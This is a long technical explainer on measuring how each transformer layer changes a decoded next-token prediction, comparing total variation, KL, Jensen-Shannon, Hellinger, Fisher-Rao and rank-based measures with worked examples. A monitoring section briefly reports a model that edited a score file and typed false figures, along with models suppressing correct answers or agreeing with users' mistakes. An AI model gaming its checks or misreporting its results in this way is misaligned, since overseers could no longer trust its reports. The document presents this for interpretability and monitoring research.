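# Measuring how much each layer changes a language model's prediction: KL, Hellinger, Fisher-Rao, total variation and rank-based measures

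## What is being measured when a prediction changes from layer to layer?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. It computes each estimate in a series of stages called layers, and only the last layer produces the output that a user sees. Since 2020, researchers have also decoded the intermediate layers, so for a single word of output they can list what the model would have predicted after each layer.

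To measure how much a layer changes the prediction, we compare the probabilities before and after it. The KL divergence averages the log ratio of the probabilities. The Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances use their square roots, total variation measures how much probability has moved, and rank-based measures use only the order of the candidates. These measures can give different results for the same layer, and sometimes contradictory ones.

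### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, the units of text it works with. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer one may take several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The full set of tokens is called the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

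Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through its layers. Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, the model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, use for their experiments, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "France". A multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to the vector, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it out as a sum. For one position, after layer ℓ:

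h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_k and m_k are what the attention and the perceptron of layer k added.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

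p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. A token whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's gets about ten times its probability. For the France prompt, a competent model gives "Paris" most of the total.

### Reading a prediction out of a middle layer

The unembedding normally runs once, at the top. But every layer adds to a vector of the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying it earlier. That is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced:

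p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalisation. At the last layer the formula gives the model's output exactly, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports checking this for every prompt it used. A derivation by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, shows what the formula assumes at earlier layers. The true output depends on h_ℓ plus everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ.

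Researchers call any method of this kind a lens, or a readout. Another is the tuned lens, from the same paper by Belrose and colleagues, which first applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) to the state. They train this map separately for each layer to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the final one. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), multiplies the state by the average linear effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer's states, at the current position and at later ones. It therefore highlights words that the state tends to make the model say at some point, not necessarily the model's best guess for the next token. Both lenses have to be fitted on a body of text, and He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found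 that changing that text can change the tokens the lenses produce.

Belrose and colleagues call the resulting sequence of distributions the prediction trajectory. *Comparing prediction trajectories*, a documentation page for their Tuned Lens software, treats it as a three-dimensional array of layers by positions by vocabulary. Here the term means one slice of that array, the sequence p_0, p_1, …, p_L at a single position, where L is the last layer. For the France prompt, the position of interest is the last one, "is", where Gemma-3-4B-it yields 35 distributions, including the one from the starting vector. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the trajectory as usually running from diffuse early predictions to sharp final ones.

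### Three comparisons that look alike on a graph

Plots of how predictions change with depth tend to look the same: layer number along the bottom, some measure of difference up the side. Yet the two distributions under comparison vary from study to study. An invented example makes the trouble visible. Suppose a model has 22 layers, only three tokens are in play for "The capital of France is", and the trajectory ends like this:

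| | Paris | Lyon | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Layer 21 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Layer 22 (final) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The difference between the predictions at one layer and the next is called the step, and it measures how much a particular layer changed the prediction. Layer 21 moved 0.75 of the probability from "the" to "Lyon", which is a very large step.

One can also compare each layer with the final output, which measures how far the prediction is from its final form. Layers 20 and 21 each have 0.75 of their probability on a token that is about to lose it. They are equally far from the final output under any measure that treats all tokens alike, because their rows differ only by a swap of the values for "Lyon" and "the", and the final row gives those two tokens the same value. A graph of distance from the output therefore stays level across layer 21,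 and someone who read it as a record of what each layer did would wrongly conclude that layer 21 did nothing.

The last comparison is between two prompts at the same layer. Replacing "France" with "Italy", for example, shows at what depth the changed word begins to affect the prediction. If "the" leads for both prompts at layer 20, the two distributions hardly differ there, and they diverge only when "Paris" takes the lead for one prompt and "Rome" for the other. The Tuned Lens documentation makes this comparison with Tolkien's verse about the One Ring, replacing "Ring" with "Model" and plotting the total variation between the predictions for the two versions at every layer of a small model.

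Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, made the same kind of comparison with words such as "bank", placed once in a sentence about a river and once in a sentence about money. In three models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the vectors for the two senses were most distinct in the middle layers, while the KL divergence between the decoded predictions was greatest in the final ones. This doesn't show that the final layers change the prediction most, because the gap between two prompts at a given layer includes what earlier layers contributed, and it can be widest in the final layers even if it grew by small amounts throughout. The selection of sentences also matters a little, since Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose next-token predictions already differed by a set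 amount of KL divergence, which made some gap at the end certain.

### The choice of measure in the first logit lens post

In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist tried three measures on the same activations. These came from running the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

The first set of plots printed the top guess at each layer. After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" at intermediate layers and a comma at the final layer, while the real text continued with "billion". The plots show vividly how a prediction forms, but the post calls the top guess "a reductive window" on the full distribution, because it leaves out every lower-ranked token.

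The second set of plots showed how the model's final top token ranked at every earlier layer. A token not yet in first place might already rank third or tenth out of about fifty thousand, and in most cases the final token was near the top by the middle layers. One exception was a sentence that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked far down the list until the very last layers.

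For the third set of plots, nostalgebraist computed the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, as a more "holistic" comparison. These plots also included the input, which seemed to disappear after a single layer. At that point the decoded state already looked more like the final output than like the input, and it approached the output smoothly over the remaining layers.

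A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence is not a distance, because it gives different values in the two directions and a detour can be shorter than the direct route. KL values therefore don't justify picturing the prediction as jumping away from the input and then moving smoothly along a path to the output. In an addendum, nostalgebraist accepted the point and plotted the divergence of every layer from the input instead. The new plots still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. Their values never reached 30, the top of the colour scale, which the original plots had far exceeded. The ranks also suggested a less abrupt change. Input tokens often stayed ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of that size, and the first "plasma" in the repetition example was preserved strikingly well.

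So the finding about the vanishing input became considerably weaker when the reference point and the measure changed, even though the model and the text stayed the same. The post compares each layer with the output or, in the addendum, with the input, but never with a neighbouring layer. It therefore shows only that the prediction approaches the output smoothly. The prediction could still change a lot from one layer to the next while its distance from the output barely changes, as with layer 21 above.

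### Answers that lead in the middle and lose at the end

Much of the interest in these trajectories comes from people who want to monitor models and suspect that the output leaves things out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which a model, asked to improve a system's score, edited the score file instead. The Jacobian lens showed the word "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures. A simpler worry is that a model may have the right answer internally but leave it out of its reply. Someone who sees only the reply can't tell whether the model never had the answer or ranked it first at layer 10 but no longer did by layer 14.

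Two papers report clear cases of the second kind. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, prompts that contained misleading worked examples. Under the logit lens, the correct answer ranked first nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 but never by layer 14. The rate also fell over those layers on control prompts, to 49%, so part of the drop is not due to the misleading examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar pattern when models count the letters in a word, with late layers suppressing a correct count that was already present.

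A late fall in a word's probability can also come from the model following an instruction rather than losing the truth, as in an example from *Semantic Gravity Wells*. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracked the probability of a word that the prompt had told a model to avoid. The probability stayed near zero through layer 21 of 28. It then peaked around layer 25 and dropped when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model disobeyed.

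Other changes in the top token are even less remarkable. When Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Jacobian lens showed "Texas" and then "Austin" at the last position, and "Texas" looks like an intermediate step towards the answer. Some late changes may also come from the readout. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, averaged Phi-2's trajectories over a dataset about countries. The prediction still fluctuated between layers 25 and 32 under the logit lens, but under their own readout it stayed on the correct token after reaching it.

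Mixing up the comparisons can also mislead a monitor. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for late overrides in models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. At each layer, it measured the difference in the answer's average log-odds between two groups of prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B this difference grew steadily up to the final layer, and the paper concludes that there was no separate override in the middle. This is useful evidence that the pattern is not universal. But the measure compares group averages, so its steady rise does not by itself rule out a reversal within a single trajectory.

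All these studies tracked a known answer. A monitor often doesn't have one, so it must use a general measure of how much the prediction changed, and the choice of measure determines which changes it detects. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) used two measures to compare each layer's prediction with the final output in models of protein sequences. Agreement on the top candidates was often high from early on and stayed fairly stable, whereas KL divergence fell mostly in the late layers. This suggests that the ranking had mostly settled long before the end, while the late layers were still changing the prediction, mainly by adjusting confidence.

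A layer can change the model's first choice while moving very little probability, which makes the amount moved an awkward measure for someone looking for dropped answers. If "Paris" goes from 0.48 to 0.46 and "Lyon" goes from 0.46 to 0.48, the first choice changes although only 0.02 of the probability has moved. If "Paris" instead rises from 0.55 to 0.95, twenty times as much probability moves and the first choice stays the same.

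## How does each measure turn two predictions into one number?

In this example, a layer sharpens a model's prediction of the token that follows "The capital of France is". Before the layer, the distribution p gives "Paris" 0.60, "Lyon" 0.30, and "the" and "a" 0.05 each. After it, the distribution q gives "Paris" 0.90, "Lyon" 0.08, and "the" and "a" 0.01 each. A real model spreads some probability over its whole vocabulary, but four tokens are enough to work through every measure by hand.

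| Token | p | q | Absolute difference | √(pq) | p ln(p/q) | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.7348 | −0.2433 | 0.3649 |
| Lyon | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.1549 | 0.3965 | −0.1057 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0224 | 0.0805 | −0.0161 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0224 | 0.0805 | −0.0161 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.9345 | 0.3142 | 0.2270 |

### Total variation

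Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i| = ½ × 0.60 = 0.30

The sum is halved because it counts any probability that moves between tokens twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. In the example, "Paris" gained 0.30, of which 0.22 came from "Lyon" and 0.04 from each of the others. The measure runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no token has nonzero probability in both.

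Total variation, 0.30 in this example, determines how well someone can guess which distribution a token came from. Suppose someone picks one of the two distributions, draws a single token from it and shows the guesser only that token. The best strategy is to name the distribution that makes the token more probable, which is q for "Paris" and p for anything else. This guess is wrong 60% of the time when the source is p and 10% of the time when it is q, so the two error rates sum to 0.70, or 1 − 0.30. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives the general rule that the smallest achievable sum of the two error rates is 1 minus the total variation. If a fair coin decides the source, the guesser is right 65% of the time, which beats blind guessing by 15 percentage points, or half the total variation.

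This game only illustrates what a value of 0.30 means. Measuring a decoded layer doesn't require playing it, because a lens gives both distributions in full.

### KL divergence and its two orders

In the average of log ratios that makes up the KL divergence, the distribution written first supplies the weights:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i) = −0.2433 + 0.3965 + 0.0805 + 0.0805 = 0.314

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i) = 0.3649 − 0.1057 − 0.0161 − 0.0161 = 0.227

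Individual terms in the KL sum can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit. Natural logarithms give a value in nats, which can be converted to bits by dividing by ln 2.

The KL divergence can be understood as the average rate at which evidence builds up per token. Suppose tokens come from q, and an observer who doesn't know this keeps a running score for q against p. Each "Paris" adds ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.405 to the score, each "Lyon" subtracts 1.32, and each "the" or "a" subtracts 1.61. Since 90% of the draws are "Paris", the score rises by 0.227 per token on average. If the tokens come from p instead, the score for p against q rises by 0.314 per token on average. Evidence builds up faster in this case because 40% of the draws are words to which q gives much less probability than p does.

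The KL divergence can also be read as extra code length. An efficient code gives short codewords to probable tokens, ideally with a length of −ln(probability). *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), a thesis, describes the KL divergence as the penalty for building the code on the wrong distribution. Tokens from q take 0.389 nats each on average with a code made for q, and 0.616 with a code made for p. The difference is KL(q‖p) = 0.227 nats, about a third of a bit per token. Coding tokens from p with the code for q takes an extra 0.314 nats, or 0.45 bits, per token.

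The same thesis shows how much the divergence can differ between the two orders, using a fair die and a loaded one that always lands on an even number. A run of 2, 4, 4, 2, 6 suggests the loaded die but doesn't prove it, and the divergence of the loaded die from the fair one is only ln 2. A single 3 proves that the die is fair, and the divergence of the fair die from the loaded one is infinite. A code made for the loaded die may have no codeword for a 3.

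Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the KL divergence between two decoded predictions is finite unless a probability is rounded to zero. It can still be very large, for reasons that depend on the order. KL(q‖p) is large when a layer greatly raises the probability of a token that the earlier prediction had nearly ruled out, and KL(p‖q) is large when a layer reduces a likely token's probability to almost zero. In the example, the fall of "Lyon" contributes 0.3965 to KL(p‖q), which is more than the total because the rise of "Paris" contributes a negative term. If a study reports "the KL divergence" of this step without giving the order, readers can't tell which of two values it reports, and one is 38% larger than the other.

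Some studies use a simpler relative of the KL divergence, the cross-entropy of the output token, which is −ln of the probability that a layer gives to the token the model produced. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, compute it at every layer, together with other features of the readout, to predict whether a model's answer is correct. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from a distribution with all its probability on the output token. In the example, it falls from 0.511 to 0.105 for "Paris". It depends only on the probability of "Paris", so it would be the same whether "Lyon" had kept all of the remaining 0.10 or none of it.

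The Jensen-Shannon divergence gets rid of both the order and the infinities. It compares each distribution with their midpoint m, here (0.75, 0.19, 0.03, 0.03), and averages the two results:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) = ½ × 0.0542 + ½ × 0.0729 = 0.0636

No token can be more than twice as probable under p or q as under m, so the result can't exceed ln 2, about 0.693. It measures how much information, in nats, one token gives about which of two equally likely sources produced it. Liu and colleagues use this measure to compare the logit-lens predictions just before and just after a layer's feedforward block (the multilayer perceptron), so their comparison covers only part of the layer's step.

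### Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distance

Hellinger and Fisher-Rao use the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates. The squares of these coordinates sum to 1, so each prediction is a point on a sphere of radius 1. The old prediction becomes the point (0.775, 0.548, 0.224, 0.224) and the new one (0.949, 0.283, 0.100, 0.100). The affinity, the sum of √(pq), is the cosine of the angle between the two points. Here it is 0.9345, so the angle is 0.364 radians, or about 21 degrees.

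The Hellinger distance comes from the straight line, or chord, that joins the two points through the inside of the sphere. The chord is 0.362 long. Dividing by √2 puts the measure on a scale from 0 to 1:

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i)) = √(1 − 0.9345) = √0.0655 = 0.256

Definitions of the squared Hellinger distance differ in scale. Vallinayagam and colleagues define it as Σ(√p − √q)², without the factor of a half, so their value for this step would be 0.131 instead of 0.0655. The formulas below are converted to the scale from 0 to 1.

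Total variation describes a guess from a single token, while the Hellinger distance determines how many tokens an observer needs to tell the two sources apart reliably. Probabilities of independent draws multiply, and so do their square roots, so the affinity for two draws is the square of the affinity for one. For n draws it is 0.9345 to the power n. Total variation has no such rule, as Vallinayagam and colleagues note, so statisticians use the Hellinger distance for repeated draws. The number of draws needed to reduce the sum of the two error rates to a tenth is within a constant factor of 1/H², which is about 15 for the sharpening step. Bounds between affinity and total variation put the actual number between 13 and 34.

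Two pairs of coins show why Hellinger distance differs from total variation. The first pair is a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. The second is a coin that always lands heads and one that does so 90% of the time. Both pairs have a total variation of 0.10, so they are equally hard to tell apart on a single toss. With repeated tosses, 22 are enough for the second pair, because a single tail rules out the always-heads coin, while the first pair requires at least 164. The squared Hellinger distance reflects this difference, at 0.051 for the second pair and 0.005 for the first.

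This rule assumes that the two sources are about equally likely to begin with. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give a case where it fails. Source A never produces a certain token, and source B produces it with a small probability ε. If B is the rare source, an observer can assume A until the token appears, and needs a number of draws proportional to 1/ε. If A is the rare source, only a long absence of the token can outweigh the initial odds against A, and the number of draws grows by a further factor that depends on how rare A is. The Hellinger distance is symmetric, so it has the same value in both cases.

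The Fisher-Rao distance keeps to the surface of the sphere. It begins with a rule for the length of a very small change in the probabilities:

ds² = Σ (dp_i)² / p_i

Under this rule the same shift counts for more at a rare token than at a common one. Moving 0.01 adds 0.0020 to the squared length at a token that has 0.05, and only 0.00017 at one that has 0.60. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, who use both distances to train a language model on the predictions of a better-informed copy of itself, show how the rule leads to the sphere. Writing u_i = √p_i turns it into ds² = 4 Σ (du_i)², which is four times the ordinary squared length on the sphere. The shortest path between two predictions is therefore an arc, and its length is twice the angle:

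FR(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(p_i q_i)) = 2 × 0.364 = 0.728

The Fisher-Rao distance is twice the angle between the square-root vectors of the two distributions. Its largest possible value is π, reached when the distributions have no token in common and the vectors are at a right angle. Statisticians single out the Fisher information metric, which defines small lengths here, because of Chentsov's theorem: it is the only metric, up to scale, that keeps lengths the same under every transformation that loses no statistical information.

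### How the measures are related

The next table adds a small step and a swap to the sharpening step. The small step goes from the same starting point to (0.62, 0.29, 0.045, 0.045). The swap is layer 21 of the invented model from earlier, where "Lyon" and "the" exchanged probabilities of 0.05 and 0.80.

| Measure | Range | Small step | Sharpening step | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
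| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | 0.0160 | 0.256 | 0.671 |
| Fisher-Rao | 0 to π | 0.0453 | 0.728 | 1.977 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0 to ∞ | 0.00103 | 0.314 | 2.079 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0 to ∞ | 0.00102 | 0.227 | 2.079 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to ln 2 | 0.000256 | 0.0636 | 0.399 |

Hellinger and Fisher-Rao depend on the same quantity, the affinity, and each can be worked out from the other:

H = √2 sin(FR / 4)

This function always increases between 0 and π, so Hellinger and Fisher-Rao rank single steps in the same order. They are also close to proportional. The Fisher-Rao value is about 2.83 times the Hellinger value for very small steps and 3.14 times for the largest possible one, so for ranking single steps, choosing between them is little more than choosing a unit. The choice can matter when several steps are averaged or, especially, added, because Fisher-Rao measures length along the surface while Hellinger measures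 chords, and the two kinds of length add differently.

No such function connects the Hellinger distance with total variation. In the same invented model, layer 22 took "Paris" from 0.15 to 0.90 and "Lyon" from 0.80 to 0.05. Layers 21 and 22 both moved 0.75 of the probability, so their total variation is equal, but the Hellinger distance is larger at layer 21 (0.671 against 0.619). "Lyon" changes by a factor of 16 at both layers, while the other token that moves changes by a factor of 16 at layer 21 and only 6 at layer 22. That difference affects measures built on ratios or square roots.

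#### Small steps

For small steps most of the measures turn into multiples of one another. Let ε_i be the change in token i's probability, and let Q be the sum of ε_i²/p_i, the squared length under the Fisher rule. Jukić and Titov expand each measure for small changes. The first-order terms vanish because the changes sum to zero, and what remains is

KL(p‖q) ≈ KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ Q, H² ≈ ⅛ Q, FR² ≈ Q

so that KL ≈ ½ FR² and H² ≈ ⅛ FR². The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also about ⅛ Q. In the small step above Q is exactly 0.002. Half the squared Fisher-Rao distance is 0.00102, which agrees with both KL values to within 1%, and an eighth of it is 0.000256, the squared Hellinger distance to three digits.

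Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the approximation for KL on 11 language models. He made small changes to their internal states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, and compared the resulting KL divergence in the output with the quadratic formula's prediction. Over 99 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula works well for small changes, but Picozzi deliberately kept his changes small, and a whole layer often makes a larger one.

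The sharpening step is large enough to make the approximations less accurate. Half the squared Fisher-Rao distance is 0.265, which lies between the two KL values but matches neither. The approximation for squared Hellinger distance is closer, predicting 0.0662 when the actual value is 0.0655. The KL approximation must fail when KL is large enough, because Fisher-Rao distance never exceeds π, so half its square never exceeds 4.93, while KL can grow without limit.

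For the sharpening step, four times the squared Hellinger distance is 0.262, which falls between the two orders of KL. This is because, as Jukić and Titov explain, both orders are limiting cases of one family, the α-divergences, and four times the squared Hellinger distance is at the midpoint of that family, where swapping the two distributions does not change the value.

#### Inequalities that hold for steps of any size

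Some limits apply however large the step is. Between Hellinger and total variation they are

H² ≤ TV ≤ H √(2 − H²)

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) lists these limits in this sharp form, and Vallinayagam and colleagues use a slightly looser upper limit. The lower limit holds because, for any token, (√p − √q)² is at most |√p − √q| times (√p + √q), which equals |p − q|. Summing over tokens and halving gives H² ≤ TV. For the sharpening step, the limits are 0.066 and 0.356, and the actual total variation is 0.30. The limits are wide apart, so either measure gives only a rough idea of the other. But they do guarantee that if a sequence of steps shrinks to zero by one measure, it also shrinks to zero by the other.

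Pinsker's inequality connects KL with total variation:

KL(p‖q) ≥ 2 TV²

KL is at least twice the square of total variation, in either order, because total variation is symmetric. In the example, 2 × 0.30² is 0.18, and the KL values of 0.314 and 0.227 both exceed it. The factor of 2 is the largest for which the bound always holds. *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010) describes one way to derive the bound with this factor, using an inequality by Topsøe that relates the Jensen-Shannon divergence to total variation.

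For large divergences Pinsker's inequality says nothing useful. The swap at layer 21 has a KL divergence of ln 8, or 2.079, from which Pinsker's inequality concludes that the total variation is at most 1.02. It could never have been above 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality does better in this range:

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives an upper limit of 0.935 on total variation for the swap, where the true value is 0.75. *On f-Divergences* (2018) reports that Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit when KL is below 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle-Huber does above that. Bretagnolle-Huber can be derived from the affinity. Because the logarithm is concave, KL is never less than −2 ln(affinity), so a given KL sets a minimum for the affinity. The upper limit in the Hellinger inequality equals √(1 − affinity²), and substituting that minimum gives the Bretagnolle-Huber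 limit.

A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation, but for language models the reverse isn't guaranteed in practice. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* gives a bound in the reverse direction, KL(p‖q) ≤ (2/η) TV², which applies when every token has a probability of at least η under q. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the least probable one can't have a probability above 1/50,257, and 2/η is at least 100,514. The bound is nearly useless at that size because it allows a KL divergence of 10 for a step that moves only 1% of the probability.

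### Measures that use only the order

The sharpening step leaves "Paris" first, "Lyon" second and the other two tied behind them, so any rank-based measure should show no change, but the actual result depends partly on how the measure handles ties.

The simplest rank-based measure, which nostalgebraist plotted, is the rank of the final top token at each earlier layer. It runs from 1 to the size of the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, the rank of the token the model selected. Raw differences in rank can mislead, because a climb from 10,000th place to 5,000th counts as 5,000 and a climb from second to first counts as 1, although only the move to first place changes the model's answer. Liu and colleagues also record whether the output token belongs to the smallest set of leading tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability. This feature depends on the probabilities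 as well as the ranks. For example, "Lyon" drops out of the 90% set after the sharpening step even though it stays in second place.

Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that appear in the top k of both predictions, divided by k, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It ignores order within the top k. If "Paris" and "Lyon" swap the first two places, the top-1 overlap falls from 1 to 0, but the top-2 and top-10 overlaps stay at 1.

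Kendall's tau compares how the two lists order each pair of tokens. A pair counts +1 if both lists put it in the same order and −1 if they put it in opposite orders. Without ties, tau is the sum of these counts divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical orders.

Rank-biased overlap avoids the choice of a single k by averaging over all of them. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the formula as

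RBO = ((1 − s)/s) Σ_d A_d s^d

where A_d is the overlap of the top d items and s, the persistence, is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst picks. (They write it as p.) The result runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists. A low persistence puts nearly all the weight on the top of the list, and a high one spreads it further down. At s = 0.9 the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight.

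Suppose a layer swaps the top two tokens and leaves every other rank alone. Only A_1 changes, from 1 to 0, so RBO equals the persistence, s. The same swap scores 0.9 with s = 0.9 but 0.5 with s = 0.5, so an RBO value is hard to interpret unless the persistence is reported with it. Kendall's tau barely changes, falling from 1 to about 0.999999998, because the swap reverses only one of the roughly 1.26 billion token pairs in GPT-2's vocabulary.

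### Ties and long tails

Tied logits are a problem for rank-based measures because these measures sort the tokens. Total variation, KL, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and Fisher-Rao involve no sorting, so ties don't affect them. Models often compute in low precision, which makes exact ties likely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Jukić and Titov used for their training runs, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens will contain many equal logits.

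In the sharpening example, "the" and "a" are tied both before and after. Of the six pairs of tokens, five keep their order and one is tied, and a tied pair counts as 0. Dividing by all six pairs gives a tau of 0.83, even though the order hasn't changed. This version, tau-a, is the average over all ways of breaking the ties at random. The other common version, tau-b, divides by the number of untied pairs when both lists have the same ties, so it gives 1 here. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) builds on tau-b. Tau-b seems the better choice for comparing layers, since a measure of change should show no change when the order stays the same.

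Ties are also a problem for the top-3 overlap, because only one of the two tied tokens fits into third place. Corsi and Urbano distinguish three ways of handling ties in rank-biased overlap. The first treats tied items as sharing a rank, so both enter the list, and the overlap in the example is 1. The second averages over all possible orders, which gives 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. The third corrects for the information lost to ties, as tau-b does. They warn against breaking ties by an arbitrary label, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists, which makes the lists look more alike than they are. In rankings from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, breaking ties by document number instead of at random changed the score by more than the usual two-decimal rounding in 10% of comparisons. In synthetic rankings, it did so in 66%. Software that breaks ties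 by a token's number in the vocabulary would inflate the similarity of two layers in the same way.

The long tail of improbable tokens affects the measures very differently. It affects Kendall's tau most, because tau gives a pair of tokens ranked around 40,000th the same weight as the top two. Vigna found the same effect when ranking about four million Wikipedia pages by importance. Two standard scores, the number of incoming links and PageRank, produced nearly the same top pages, but the tau between them was only 0.75. Among pages with just one or two incoming links, it was 0.31. The order of the obscure pages was mostly noise, and they far outnumbered the top pages. Vigna's remedy is to give more weight to pairs near the top. He is wary of weights that fall exponentially, as in rank-biased overlap, because on a very long list they leave almost everything below the top uncounted. But he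 accepts them where only the first few items matter, which is the case for someone who wants to know which answer leads.

For the measures that use probabilities, the tail's effect depends on how much probability it holds. Jukić and Titov saved computation by keeping only the top 1,024 tokens of each distribution they compared, out of vocabularies of 100,000 to 152,000. At the positions that mattered most for training, those tokens held more than 99.9% of the probability in the prediction the model was learning from. Suppose the tail held 0.001 of the probability and a layer moved all of it to entirely different tokens in the tail. Total variation would be 0.001, the Hellinger distance 0.032 and Fisher-Rao 0.089. The last two are still small, but they are much larger than total variation because they use square roots of the probabilities. KL has no upper limit. If every token in that tail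 became a million times less probable, the tail would contribute 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014, to KL(p‖q), and the contribution would keep growing as those probabilities approached zero.

Those figures describe final outputs, where probability is concentrated on a few tokens. In the predictions of early layers, thousands of tokens can share a substantial part of the probability, so even total variation can be large when only the probabilities of implausible answers have changed.

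## Which differences should a measure ignore?

A layer can change a model's logits without changing its prediction. For example, if it adds 5 to every logit, the probabilities stay the same, so any sensible measure of change should give zero. One way to choose between measures is therefore to list the transformations that should make no difference and check which measures are unaffected by them.

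For next-token predictions, the changes that a measure might ignore usually include adding a constant to all logits, relabelling the tokens, merging several tokens into one, splitting one token into several, and rescaling the logits. Hardly anyone would want a measure to change when a constant is added. Ignoring rescaling is more debatable, because rescaling changes how confident the model is.

### Adding a constant and relabelling tokens

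Any measure computed from probabilities ignores a constant added to every logit, but measures computed from raw logits do not. For example, adding 1 to each of GPT-2's logits moves the logit vector a straight-line distance of about 224, the square root of the vocabulary size. Subtracting the average logit from every logit before comparing fixes this, as Xu (2026) does in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Below, "logit distance" means the straight-line distance between two such centred vectors, which statisticians call the Aitchison distance. It is 1.68 for the sharpening step of the previous section, in which the probability of "Paris" rose from 0.60 to 0.90.

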